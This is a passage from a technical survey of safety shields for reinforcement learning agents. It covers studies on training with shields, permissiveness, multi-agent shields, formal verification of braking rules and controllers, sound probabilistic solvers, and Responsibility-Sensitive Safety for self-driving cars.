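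Penalties can have drawbacks too. Alshiekh and colleagues found that, on the grid with the circling robot, the agent learned the shortest route only when it submitted a ranked list of three actions and recorded no penalties. Versions that submitted a single action or recorded penalties settled on longer routes.

The ranked list also helps explain why shielded agents learned quickly. When the shield rejects all three suggestions, the agent can update four estimates after one step, three for the rejected actions and one for the executed action. Some of the speedup therefore came from these extra updates rather than from skipping hopeless situations.

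Alshiekh and colleagues also show that an algorithm's proof of convergence, the proof that it eventually finds the best policy, still holds when a shield is added. The environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on all such processes converges on this one. The policy it finds is the best one available under the shield.

The argument requires the shield to choose its replacements by a fixed rule and the agent to see any memory the shield uses. In the tank, for example, the shield tracks how long ago the valve last switched. If the agent sees only the water level, the same command at the same level will sometimes work and sometimes not, for no reason the agent can detect.

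### Training with a shield and then removing it

An agent that has never crashed may not have learned to avoid crashing. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its colour or by making the other snake crash into it.

The shield in this study is probabilistic and runs its calculations during the game. A snake can only change course at crossings, so the shield uses the time the snake spends in a corridor to assess every exit from the next crossing. It considers every position the opponent could have reached by then and computes the lowest achievable risk of a collision over a limited number of further steps. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Könighofer and colleagues compare this with an earlier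 shield for a similar game, which took about six hours to compute in advance for ten steps. The new shield's computation time still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The first experiment used a simple agent whose only input was the distance to the next apple. With the shield in place, the agent trained with it won 96 of 100 games, while the agent trained without it won 54. This comparison probably overstates the shield's benefit, because the agent had no information from which to learn to avoid the other snake.

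They then trained agents with neural networks that could see both snakes. Some trained with an "informed" shield, which also gave the agent a penalty of −100 for each action it blocked. One set of agents earned its largest reward for winning by any means, which encouraged them to take risks near the opponent. The table shows how many of 1,000 games these agents won after training. The percentages are the risks above which the training shield blocked a move. The shield in the right-hand column always used 1%.

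| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield at 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield at 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield at 50% | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. With a shield in place after training, all four agents did about equally well, and none lost a game through a collision. Without a shield after training, the agent that had trained unshielded was clearly the best.

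The penalties recovered only part of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early for the agent to learn much from them. The shield blocks moves that might lead to a collision several steps later, so the agent is penalized in a position where nothing seems wrong. An unshielded agent is penalized when it crashes, which makes it much clearer what the penalty is for.

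A second set of agents earned more for apples and nothing for trapping the opponent. Without their shield, these agents also committed more violations than the agent trained without one, although a strict informed shield reduced the number considerably. During training, the 1% shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision. This gave the opponent time to finish first, so agents with this shield earned slightly less than those with the 50% shield.

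Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training. Their table also suggests that if crashes in training are harmless, as in a simulator, designers can train the agent without a shield and add one before deployment. In this game, such an agent won 913 games with the shield and would have won 870 without it. If the agent has to train in the real world, designers need the shield from the start and should expect the agent to depend on it.

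### Intervening less often

A strict shield can block almost all of an agent's choices, as in the corridor, where it let through only 2% of a greedy agent's choices. Designers can sometimes allow the agent more freedom without accepting more risk, for example by reducing unnecessary interventions. These are common because many shields block more than the worst-case rule requires, as when they divide the state space into coarse cells.

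Shi and colleagues attempt this with the short programs they generate. Their main example is a pendulum that a neural network has to balance upright. The pendulum starts within 20° of vertical, turning at no more than 20° per second, and must stay within 30° of vertical and below 30° per second. The method builds the shield in two stages.

The first stage produces the linear formula that serves as the fallback controller. To verify it, the method computes the formula's maximal output admissible set, which contains every starting state from which the formula would keep the pendulum within its limits forever, according to a linear approximation of the physics. If some permitted starting states lie outside the set, the method uses them as counterexamples, adjusts the coefficients and checks again. The initial formula failed at an angle of 20° and an angular velocity of 20° per second. Changing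 one coefficient from −1.902 to −1.913 and the other from 1.000 to 0.989 fixed it.

The second stage sets λ, the gap between the network's command and the formula's above which the fallback takes over. For the pendulum, λ is 0.22. To find it, the method runs the system with different values and minimizes

log(V + 1) − V* / (I + 1),

where V is the number of violations, I is the number of interventions and V* is the number of interventions that prevented a violation. The score rewards a shield for intervening only when it has to.

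Shi and colleagues tested eight control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. The networks alone violated the safety requirement in 7.9% of runs. Adding either their shields or those of Zhu and colleagues reduced this to zero, but Shi and colleagues' shields intervened an average of 313 times per task, compared with 473 for the others. The gain varied widely between tasks, with interventions falling from 292 to 139 on one self-driving task but only from 18 to 17 on one with a line of four cars.

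However, the result is less certain than a worst-case guarantee. The proof covers the fallback controller only when it is in charge from the start. It does not show that λ is low enough for the fallback to take over in time, because the network could first steer the pendulum into a state from which the fallback cannot recover it. When Shi and colleagues chose λ at random instead, the systems failed in 11.7% of runs, more often than with no shield.

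A shield could avoid this problem by using the admissible set as its boundary. It would let the network take any action certain to keep the next state inside the set, and switch to the formula otherwise. This would guarantee safety within the model, and a larger set would give the network more freedom.

Even rare interventions slowed the networks. Alone, they took 13.3 steps on average to reach a steady state. With the shield they took 23.6, nearly as many as the 25.1 that the shields' own controllers needed without a network. Shi and colleagues regard the slowdown as a tradeoff for safety.

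### Choosing the best of the safe actions

The action a shield substitutes for a blocked move can be safe but useless. For example, if the shield always substitutes stopping and the agent keeps proposing the same move, the agent will stand still forever.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, choose the replacement by looking ahead. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning in which the agent also stores a model of the reward and next state that followed each action, and practises on this model between real steps. At each step, the shield does the following:

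1. It checks whether the agent's preferred actions would stay safe for the next N steps. If so, it doesn't interfere.
2. Otherwise, it copies the agent's Q-estimates for all states that the agent could reach within N + 1 steps.
3. It simulates moves from nearby states, replaces each unsafe move with the one an ordinary shield would make, and updates the copied estimates.
4. It picks the action with the highest updated estimate or, occasionally, a random action. An ordinary shield checks this action before the agent carries it out.

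The shield then discards the copy and starts over at the next step. The final check prevents a bad prediction from causing a safety violation, though the prediction can still waste time.

Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small open grid and then placed a wall across the route it had learned. With an ordinary shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping, the agent got stuck permanently. With a predictive shield, it went around in a loop at N = 0 but found a way around the wall at N = 1 and N = 2. Its routes were on average about 6% longer than the best possible ones at N = 1 and about 5% longer at N = 2. An agent retrained on the new grid found the best route. The predictive shield needed no retraining but took more computing time, at 1.15 seconds per step with N = 1 and 1.76 with N = 2, compared with 0.72 for the retrained agent.

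In another test, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third step. With the ordinary shield, the agent waited at the gate and then took the best route, while its routes with the predictive shield were about 6% longer. The ordinary shield's advantage was partly luck, since a detour would have been quicker if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later.

The predictive shield intervenes earlier than the worst-case rule requires, because it reacts to unsafe moves the agent has not yet made. This makes it less permissive than an ordinary shield, but it can be far more useful, so counting interventions is not enough to judge how much a shield hinders an agent.

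Jin and colleagues' method works best when obstacles stay still. If an obstacle can move one cell per step in any of four directions, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. That is more than half the cells in the grids they used, so a strict shield that planned three steps ahead would have few safe routes to choose from.

### Relying on other agents

When several agents share an environment, a worst-case shield for one of them normally treats the others as opponents. This can rule out every action, even if all the agents have shields and none of them would cause harm.

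*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives the example of a line of cars. Every second, each car except the leader chooses to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. It must keep the distance to the car in front above zero and below 200 metres. Cars that collide stop and cannot move again.

A car in the middle of the line cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. After such a crash, it could no longer control its distance to the car in front. It therefore cannot guarantee that it will meet its own safety requirement, so no worst-case shield exists for it.

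The solution is to design each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. The last car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe distance without that assumption. The shield of the car ahead relies on this guarantee and provides one for the next car, and so on up the line. The reasoning is not circular, because each guarantee depends only on cars further back. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the separate shields together keep the whole line safe, and the cars do not have to communicate while driving. Each shield still treats the car in front as an opponent that may brake at any moment.

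Splitting the problem also saves a lot of computing time. For three cars and a maximum distance of 50 metres, a single shield for the whole line took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, the researchers stopped computing the single shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A separate shield for the full distance took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for every car in a line of ten.

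The guarantees also made learning easier. Since no car has to account for the one behind it, its results depend only on the cars ahead, and the researchers could train the cars one at a time from front to back. The goal was to minimize the distances between cars, summed over 100 seconds. Cars that chose randomly among the permitted actions had a total of 71,871, or about 80 metres per gap. Training the cars in sequence reduced this to as little as 26,435, or about 29 metres. A single policy that controlled all the cars at once did only slightly better than random choice, probably because it had too many combinations to learn.

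This approach might allow fewer moves than a single shield for the whole line, which could approve moves that are safe only if the cars make them together. Designers also have to work out suitable guarantees themselves, and the proof no longer applies if one car in the line drives without its shield.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents that cannot communicate and see only part of their surroundings. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty cell that either may enter, but not both. A shield that checks each robot separately has to keep both out. Yang and Yoshida's method starts from the safe combinations of actions and divides them into a list for each robot, so that any choice from one list is safe with any choice from the other. Here it would let one robot enter or wait and make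 the other wait. The robots don't need to negotiate because the method settles this in advance.

The study compared two shields built in this way. The conservative one allows only actions that are safe in every collision-free arrangement of the agents, so agents often have to stand still. The permissive one computes separate lists for each combination of things the agents might see. Each agent then keeps track of the situations that fit its own observations so far and takes only actions that are safe in all of them.

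On a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles, two agents that moved at random collided in 72.7% of runs without a shield. Both shields reduced this to zero, but the conservative one was so much more restrictive than necessary that both agents reached their targets in only 5.1% of runs, compared with 92.9% with the permissive one.

How well the permissive shield works depends on what the agents can see. The 92.9% was for agents that could see two cells in every direction. Agents that could see only their own cell and the rough direction of their target reached their targets in 29.5% of runs. In another 32.5%, the shield reached a point where it could not approve any action.

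## How the rules are checked

Before engineers rely on a shield, they need to answer three questions:

- Does the rule exclude every bad outcome that the model allows?
- Does the rule always leave the agent at least one action?
- Does the program that runs on the vehicle or robot implement the rule?

A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a shield that blocks every action passes the first but fails the second. Even a correct rule can fail to protect if a programmer confuses metres with feet when implementing it.

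### A braking rule worked by hand

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a fixed obstacle. Its controller runs at least once every T seconds and chooses between accelerating at A and braking at b. If the vehicle's speed is v and it accelerates for the full T seconds, it travels vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. It then needs another (v + AT)²/(2b) to stop. The shield should therefore allow acceleration only if the distance D to the obstacle satisfies

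D ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

Multiplying out the square gives an equivalent form:

D ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(vT + AT²/2).

The term v²/(2b) is the distance the vehicle needs to stop if it brakes now, and the rest is the extra distance it needs if it accelerates first. At 10 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the vehicle needs 10 + 1.4 × 5.25 = 17.35 metres. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for a train that has to stop before the end of its assigned track.

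A simpler rule would allow acceleration whenever the vehicle could stop in time by braking now. Stopping takes 10 metres at this speed, so the rule would allow a vehicle with 12 metres left to accelerate. The table shows what happens half a second later.

| | Starting 17.35 m away | Starting 12 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after accelerating | 11 m/s | 11 m/s |
| Distance left | 12.1 m | 6.75 m |
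| Distance needed to stop | 12.1 m | 12.1 m |
| Result of full braking | Stops at the obstacle | Hits it at about 7.3 m/s |

The simpler rule checks the vehicle's ability to stop only before it accelerates, but the vehicle must still be able to stop afterwards.

The condition D ≥ v²/(2b) is an inductive invariant, which means that it holds at the start, excludes bad states and survives every permitted step. The proof has four parts:

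1. **Start.** The vehicle has to begin with enough room to stop. If it doesn't, no rule can save it.
2. **Bad states.** Since v²/(2b) is never negative, D isn't either, so the vehicle has not passed the obstacle.
3. **Braking.** In t seconds of braking, the vehicle travels vt − bt²/2. The distance it needs to stop shrinks by exactly the same amount, so the spare room stays constant.
4. **Accelerating.** In t seconds of accelerating, the spare room shrinks by (A/b + 1)(vt + At²/2). This is largest when t equals T, and the rule allows acceleration only if there is at least that much room.

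The condition therefore holds after any number of steps, and the proof covers every speed and distance without a table of states. It also shows that the vehicle always has an allowed action, since braking never violates the condition.

In this model, the condition describes the whole safe set, because a vehicle with less room than v²/(2b) will crash even under full braking. The rule is therefore no stricter than it has to be. However, b has to be the weakest braking the engineers can count on. If that were 3 m/s² instead of 5, the vehicle would need 25.4 metres of room before it could accelerate.

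### From a proof to a running monitor

Models with more cars and more variables need longer proofs, in which people make mistakes. A theorem prover is a program that checks every step. KeYmaera X, the prover that Feng and colleagues mention, uses differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine a controller's decisions with continuous motion. A safety theorem in this logic has the form

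Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe.

Here Ctrl is the controller's choice, Plant is the motion that follows, and the asterisk means any number of repetitions. The theorem is that if the starting condition holds, the vehicle is safe after every possible run. Finding the invariant is the main creative step, and people can do it interactively with the prover.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a theorem of this kind for a car in a single highway lane with another car ahead or behind. The theorem holds for trips of any length, even when reaction time and braking force vary within limits.

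Such a theorem can be trivially true because it covers no runs. In this logic, a rule is a test that ends the run if it fails, and the theorem covers only runs that pass their tests. If no action ever passes, there are no such runs. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, assume in their algorithm that at least one action always passes. Their general theorem drops this assumption, but the learning process then ends when no action is left, whereas a moving car would keep moving.

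The proof is about a model of the controller, but the real controller may be a neural network. To connect the two, the ModelPlex method turns the controller part of the model into an arithmetic formula that compares values before and after a decision. For the braking rule, the formula would require the decision to leave position and speed unchanged and to select either braking or, if enough distance is left, acceleration. If the formula is true, the proved controller could have made the same decision, so the proof applies to the network's decision.

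*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that a further proof links the monitor's formula to the model. ModelPlex proves either that the formula implies compliance with the model or that the two are equivalent. If it proves only the implication, the monitor can raise false alarms, as Fulton and Platzer point out, but it never accepts a decision that violates the model.

Computers round numbers, so even with a correct formula, they may calculate a distance just under the limit as just over it. Prebet and colleagues describe a tool called VeriPhy that generates the monitor's code together with a proof that covers the computer's arithmetic. With this step, the chain of proof runs from the safety requirement to the code.

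Fulton and Platzer tested their method on a simulated car that follows another. The rule is the same braking rule, written in terms of the distance and relative speed between the two cars. They trained one agent with the monitor and one without, then tested each learned policy from 12,848 starting positions in which a crash was avoidable. After 100,000 training steps, the policy trained without the monitor crashed from 10,492 of these positions, while the one trained with it never crashed.

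But the shielded policy drove poorly. From 12,375 positions, it fell so far behind that it lost the car in front. It followed steadily from only 473 positions, compared with 72 for the other policy. In the paper's discussion, Fulton and Platzer say the shielded policy fell behind less often, but their table shows the opposite. They also note that a controller could satisfy the rule by always increasing the distance.

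### Shields that come from a solver

Computing the safe set backward is enough to answer the first two questions, because every state in that set has an action that keeps the agent there. The safe set is itself an invariant, so engineers don't need to devise one. They still have to trust the solver, the model and the code that connects both to the agent.

For a shield that tolerates some risk, the solver also has to calculate probabilities, which is called probabilistic model checking. It usually does this in rounds that bring its estimates closer to the true values. If it stops too early, the estimates can be badly wrong.

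Suppose a drone's motor has a 1 in 10 million chance of failing at every step, whatever the agent does. Over an unlimited flight, the risk of failure is 100%. The solver starts with an estimate of zero, and after one round its estimate is 0.0000001. If it is set to stop once a round changes its estimates by less than 0.000001, it stops after that first round and reports almost no risk, so a shield that used this estimate would approve every action.

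A sound solver also calculates an upper bound and stops only when the two bounds are close. In this example, the upper bound starts at 100% and stays there. The simplest method would then need tens of millions of rounds to raise the lower bound that far, but it would never report that the drone was safe.

An upper bound on risk can get stuck above the true value when the system can stay in a loop. For example, if a parked car stays parked, its risk after the next step equals its risk now, so any number between 0 and 1 satisfies the solver's equation. An upper bound that starts at 1 will never fall, even though the true risk is zero. A sound solver has to find such loops and correct the bound. This is harder in a game, because the correction depends on whether the agent or its opponent can leave the loop.

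Pranger and Könighofer extended their shield software, Tempest, with sound methods for games that combine chance with an opponent. Their Python library TempestPy, released in June 2026, uses sound methods by default for both these games and ordinary Markov decision processes. It still has to list every state individually, which limits it to fairly small models.

Even when the mathematics is sound, the code around the solver can contain mistakes. TempestPy's users normally write a translation function that converts each of the agent's observations into a state of the shield's model. If this function mixes up two coordinates, the shield looks up the verdict for the wrong state. In MiniGridSafe, the grid library that Pranger and Könighofer supply, the software generates the model from the environment, so users don't need to write a translation function.

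### Proving a backup program

Neural networks are difficult to verify over long runs. Zhu and colleagues found that the network verifiers available in 2019 could not handle runs of unlimited length when the system's motion was complicated. They therefore verified a much simpler backup program that can take over from the network, and left the network itself unverified.

The main example is a pendulum that starts within 20° of upright and must never reach 90°. The method runs a simple program in simulation and adjusts it to imitate the network while avoiding unsafe states. The resulting program is the formula −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. If the pendulum leans right and is still moving right, the formula gives a push to the left.

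To prove the program safe, the method searches for a function E of the state with three properties:

- E is positive in every bad state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

A pendulum that starts with E at zero or below can then never reach a bad state. For the braking vehicle, E = v²/(2b) − D has all three properties if the program always brakes. If the method cannot find a suitable E, it looks for a starting state that causes trouble and searches for a program that can handle that state.

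During operation, the backup takes over whenever the network's action would lead to a state where E is positive. The backup is always available, so the agent always has an action to take. In the pendulum simulations, the shield never had to intervene.

The approved region contains only states from which the shield's backup program can recover, and a better backup might recover from many more. A shield with a weak backup can therefore block actions that a maximally permissive shield would allow, and the agent can't change this by learning.

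REVEL, the method that Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, improves the backup while the agent learns:

1. A person supplies a first backup controller and an invariant that proves it safe.
2. The method trains a neural network to imitate the backup.
3. The network learns from rewards. Before each action, a monitor checks whether every outcome in the worst-case model stays within the invariant, and the backup takes over if any does not.
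4. The method builds a new backup that imitates the improved agent, proves it safe and returns to step 2.

REVEL never has to verify the network, because the proof depends only on the backup and its invariant. Step 3 changes only the network, so it doesn't affect the proof. Step 4 does need the verifier, which can handle the backups because they are simple, with one linear formula for each region of the state space.

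The verifier tracks whole boxes of states. Suppose the braking vehicle's speed is between 10 and 11 m/s and its distance between 18 and 19 metres. After half a second of braking, its speed is between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s and its distance between about 13.1 and 14.6 metres. The new box includes a vehicle at 7.5 m/s with 13.1 metres left, which is impossible because a vehicle at that speed must have started at 10 m/s and has at least 13.6 metres left. This over-approximation can make the verifier reject a safe backup but not accept an unsafe one.

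Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks. It found better policies than methods with a fixed shield, and in many cases it kept exploration safe when constrained policy optimization did not. Constrained policy optimization takes safety into account but gives no worst-case guarantee.

### Checking that an action always remains

Shields computed from a game always leave the agent at least one allowed action, as do shields with a proved backup. Rules that engineers write by hand may together forbid every action. For example, one rule might forbid turning left, another turning right, and a third going straight on.

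*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a non-blocking shield for models whose probabilities are uncertain. The shield must be able to handle the starting state and every state that a permitted choice could lead to, whatever the environment does. By induction, an agent that obeys the shield never gets stuck.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check a stricter condition. They call a shield "proper" if, for every possible observation and state of its memory, at least one action satisfies all the rules. A solver checks this before anyone uses the shield, and if the check fails, the designers have to change the rules.

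This check can expose a rule that covers too short a time. Suppose the braking vehicle's only rule were "do not hit the obstacle in the next half second". At 10 m/s with 3 metres left, the vehicle would travel about 4.4 metres even under full braking, so no action would satisfy the rule. The solver would report this case before the vehicle moved.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that navigates with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with beams of light. Some of the shield's rules prevent collisions. Another keeps the robot from going round in circles by forbidding actions it has recently taken in the same place. To compare continuous actions, the shield sorts them into cells and treats actions in the same cell as equal.

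The rule against circling can conflict with the collision rules. If the robot keeps returning to a tight corner, it may use up all the safe actions there. The table shows how many of 500 test episodes reached a point where no action satisfied all the rules.

| Steps the shield remembers | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
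| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

For a memory of 100 steps and 30 action cells, 500 test episodes produced no failures, but the solver proved that the robot could still get stuck. This is not surprising, since at 95% confidence, 500 episodes without a failure only rule out failure rates above 0.6%.

The solver can also be too strict, because it checks combinations of observations and memories that may never occur. It is guaranteed to finish only if the current state and action fully determine the future values that the rules mention.

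To test the shield on a bad agent, the researchers removed a trained agent's access to the lidar data. Without a shield, the agent collided in 78% of runs and reached its target in 22%. The collision rules alone reduced collisions to zero and raised the success rate to 40%. Adding the rule against circling raised it to 47%, and it rose to 69% when the shield also picked the permitted turn closest to the agent's choice.

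In these last two versions, however, about 1% of runs ended in a collision. Kim and colleagues blame the sensor, which had too few beams to detect every obstacle. Their solver had proved that some action would always satisfy the rules, but the rules were based only on what the lidar detected.

### Verifying the network itself

If engineers can prove that a network always obeys a rule, they don't need a shield to enforce it. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a car that chooses its velocity v, which takes effect immediately, and must keep its position p above zero. The verifier searches for a positive p at which the network's choice of v would make p + Tv, the position after time T, zero or negative. If no such p exists, the network is safe without a monitor or a backup.

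Realistic rules make this search much harder. Prebet and colleagues applied it to two networks trained for highway driving and found many cases in which the networks broke the rule. They took these as a sign of problems in the training environment.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion on two navigation tasks. They trained more than 250 agents on each task and examined the best five. In the simpler task, a small two-dimensional world with obstacles, none of these five collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found inputs for which each of them would hit something. None of the hundreds of trained agents the researchers analyzed was safe for every input.

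In a second test without a shield, the same five agents had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these percentages refer to trials, 100 trials were too few, since an agent that collides in 0.3% of trials will get through 100 without a collision about three times in four.

A shield prevented all of these collisions but made the agents' decisions 31 to 40 times slower to compute. On average it changed fewer than 9% of actions, so most of that time went into approving actions that were already safe. Corsi and colleagues reduce the cost by finding out in advance where the network can do without the shield:

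1. They divide the possible inputs into regions and test sample points to find regions that look safe.
2. A formal verifier examines every region that passed. If it finds a single unsafe input, they reclassify the region as unsafe.
3. They merge the unsafe regions into a compact description, and the shield runs only when the agent's input falls within it.

Sampling only saves the verifier time, so a mistake in sampling does not weaken the guarantee. But the verifier relies on the rule. If the rule for the braking vehicle were "can stop now", the verifier would approve a network that accelerates with 12 metres left.

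### Rules fitted to past behaviour

Some shields use readable rules that don't come from a worst-case model. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) build such rules in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, for a simulation-based planner like the one Sheng and colleagues shielded. The planner occasionally makes a poor choice if it runs too few simulations or has a bad setting, and it is hard to find out why.

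An expert writes a rule template with gaps, such as "drive fast if the probability of a clear path is at least x". A solver then picks the x that agrees with as many of the planner's recorded decisions as possible. The expert can also set firm limits, such as requiring x to be at least 0.9. The solver doesn't have to match every decision, so the method can learn a sensible rule from records that contain mistakes.

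The resulting shield deliberately allows small deviations from the rule, because the template is only an approximation. If the rule allows high speed when the risk of collision is below 5%, the shield may also accept a risk of 5.2%, but it should not accept 40%. If no action passes, the shield uses a default that the expert considers safe.

Mazzi and colleagues tested the method on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for finding the treasure and loses 100 for finding the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point, but the sound comes from the wrong door 15% of the time. With correct settings, the planner averaged 3.70 over 1,000 runs, and the shield changed none of its decisions. With one setting badly wrong, the average fell to −4.17. A shield fitted to the faulty planner's records changed 647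 decisions and brought the average back to 3.70.

In a second test, a robot drove along a path with hidden obstacles. Even when the planner's settings were correct, the shield raised the robot's average score from 24.7 to 26.0 with only seven interventions. With the worst setting, the improvement was not statistically significant, because the rule covered only high speed and the planner also made mistakes at lower speeds.

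These results show that the shield can catch a planner's errors, but they don't show that the agent is safe in the worst case. In the tiger puzzle, the expert required at least 90% confidence before the agent could open a door. After two sounds from the same side, the agent is 97% confident of where the tiger is, so the shield could let it open a door even though it would meet the tiger about 3% of the time. A worst-case shield would never let the agent open either door, because every sound it heard might have come from the wrong side.

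The later paper *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) adds rules that limit the risk directly, for example to a 5% chance of a collision. It distinguishes this approach, which is meant for problems where some risk is unavoidable, from methods that compute winning regions.

### Letting people inspect a shield

A proof can be valid even if it is based on the wrong requirement, so it helps if someone who knows the application can look at what the shield does. The decision trees that Rieder and colleagues presented in June 2026 make this possible for shields that would otherwise be long tables.

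The top tree sorts states into four groups. In "safe" states every action passes, in "critical" states only some do, in "dangerous" states none do, and in "unsafe" states the agent has already broken the requirement. Under a worst-case rule, the safe and critical states make up the safe set. A second layer of trees explains which actions the shield allows in critical states and which action is least risky in dangerous ones.

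For a simulated three-lane highway on which the car can change speed, the shield's table has 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield would have 555 nodes, whereas the top tree has 57 and the trees below it average about 45. The top tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does, so a reviewer doesn't have to look for exceptions it omits.

The trees can be this small partly because users can supply measurements such as the distance to the nearest car in each lane. In the two-lane version, the trees show that a car may not change lanes while another car is beside it. If a reviewer saw that the shield allowed such a lane change, they would have found a mistake in the model or the requirement that a proof based on them could not detect.

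When the shield blocks an action, the software also shows how that action could lead to a violation. It collects the most likely runs that end in a violation until their combined probability exceeds the shield's risk threshold. For example, on a frozen lake where the agent may slip into holes, the runs shown for a blocked move north have probabilities that add up to 8%, just above the threshold of 7.5%. Under a worst-case rule, one possible run that ends in a violation would be enough to block the move.

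Rieder and colleagues judge how understandable the trees are by counting their nodes. They have not tested whether people can use the trees to predict what a shield will do or to find a faulty rule, and they suggest a user study as future work.

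## When the model is wrong or no action passes

A proof about a shield's model applies to a real vehicle only if five premises are true:

1. The model lists every outcome that can occur.
2. The shield reads the present state correctly.
3. The agent starts in the safe set.
4. The bad states include every harm that matters.
5. The shield answers in time.

The braking vehicle from the previous section shows what can happen when one of them is false. It travels at 10 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². Its shield lets it accelerate for half a second if it has at least 17.35 metres of free road. Unless the table gives another distance, it starts with exactly that much.

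| False premise | What differs from the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The road is wet, so the brakes manage only 4 m/s² | Hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s |
| State | The sensor reads 17.35 m, but the true distance is 16 m | Hits it at 3.7 m/s |
| Start | The vehicle starts 8 m away | Hits it at 4.5 m/s under full braking |
| Harm | The vehicle is a bus with standing passengers | Stops in time, but the passengers fall |
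| Timing | The check takes one second instead of half a second | Hits it at 9.0 m/s |

Engineers can test some of these premises directly. They can measure the largest sensor error and subtract it from the distance, time the check on the vehicle's own computer, and refuse to start the vehicle outside the safe set. The fourth premise depends on what people want to protect. The first is the hardest to establish because it concerns future events, which often depend on other people, and someone has to decide which of those events count as possible.

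### How hard the car in front can brake

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, made that decision explicit for driving. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

RSS starts from the premise that absolute safety is impossible in traffic. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot stop the cars around it from swerving into it, and it can avoid that risk only by staying parked. A worst-case rule that let other drivers do anything would therefore forbid every trip. RSS instead borrows a weaker standard from tort law, the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Under this standard, the self-driving car has to cope with anything other drivers might reasonably do and should never cause an accident, though it may still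 be involved in one.

For a car that follows another in the same lane, the required gap is

d = vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B from the start. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

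Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres and the front car needs 25, so the gap has to be 40.4 metres. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Original values | 40.4 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The rear car may manage only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
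| The front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The rear car may take 1.5 s to respond | 73.4 m |

The rear car can crash into the front car even when the shield follows its rule. If the rear car keeps the original gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the impact speed can be 6.3 m/s. If the front car stops instantly, for example by hitting a fallen boulder, the impact speed can reach 14 m/s.

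If a designer assumes the car ahead can stop instantly, the following car must always keep 65 metres, as if the car ahead were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that normal traffic could not flow that way. They conclude that regulators should set the values, since these determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others.

### What critics and regulators have said since

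The mathematics has held up fairly well. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the car-following rule prevents collisions in its model. Most of the debate is about whether real roads fit the model.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case that the formula itself misses. The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, which is enough if the front car brakes harder, as the original proof assumes. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, with the other values as before. The formula then requires no gap, because the rear car stops well short of the front car's final position. But the rear car first speeds up while the front car slows down, so it closes in by 1.9 metres before its better brakes take effect. If the cars start closer than that, they collide mid-manoeuvre.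 Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case.

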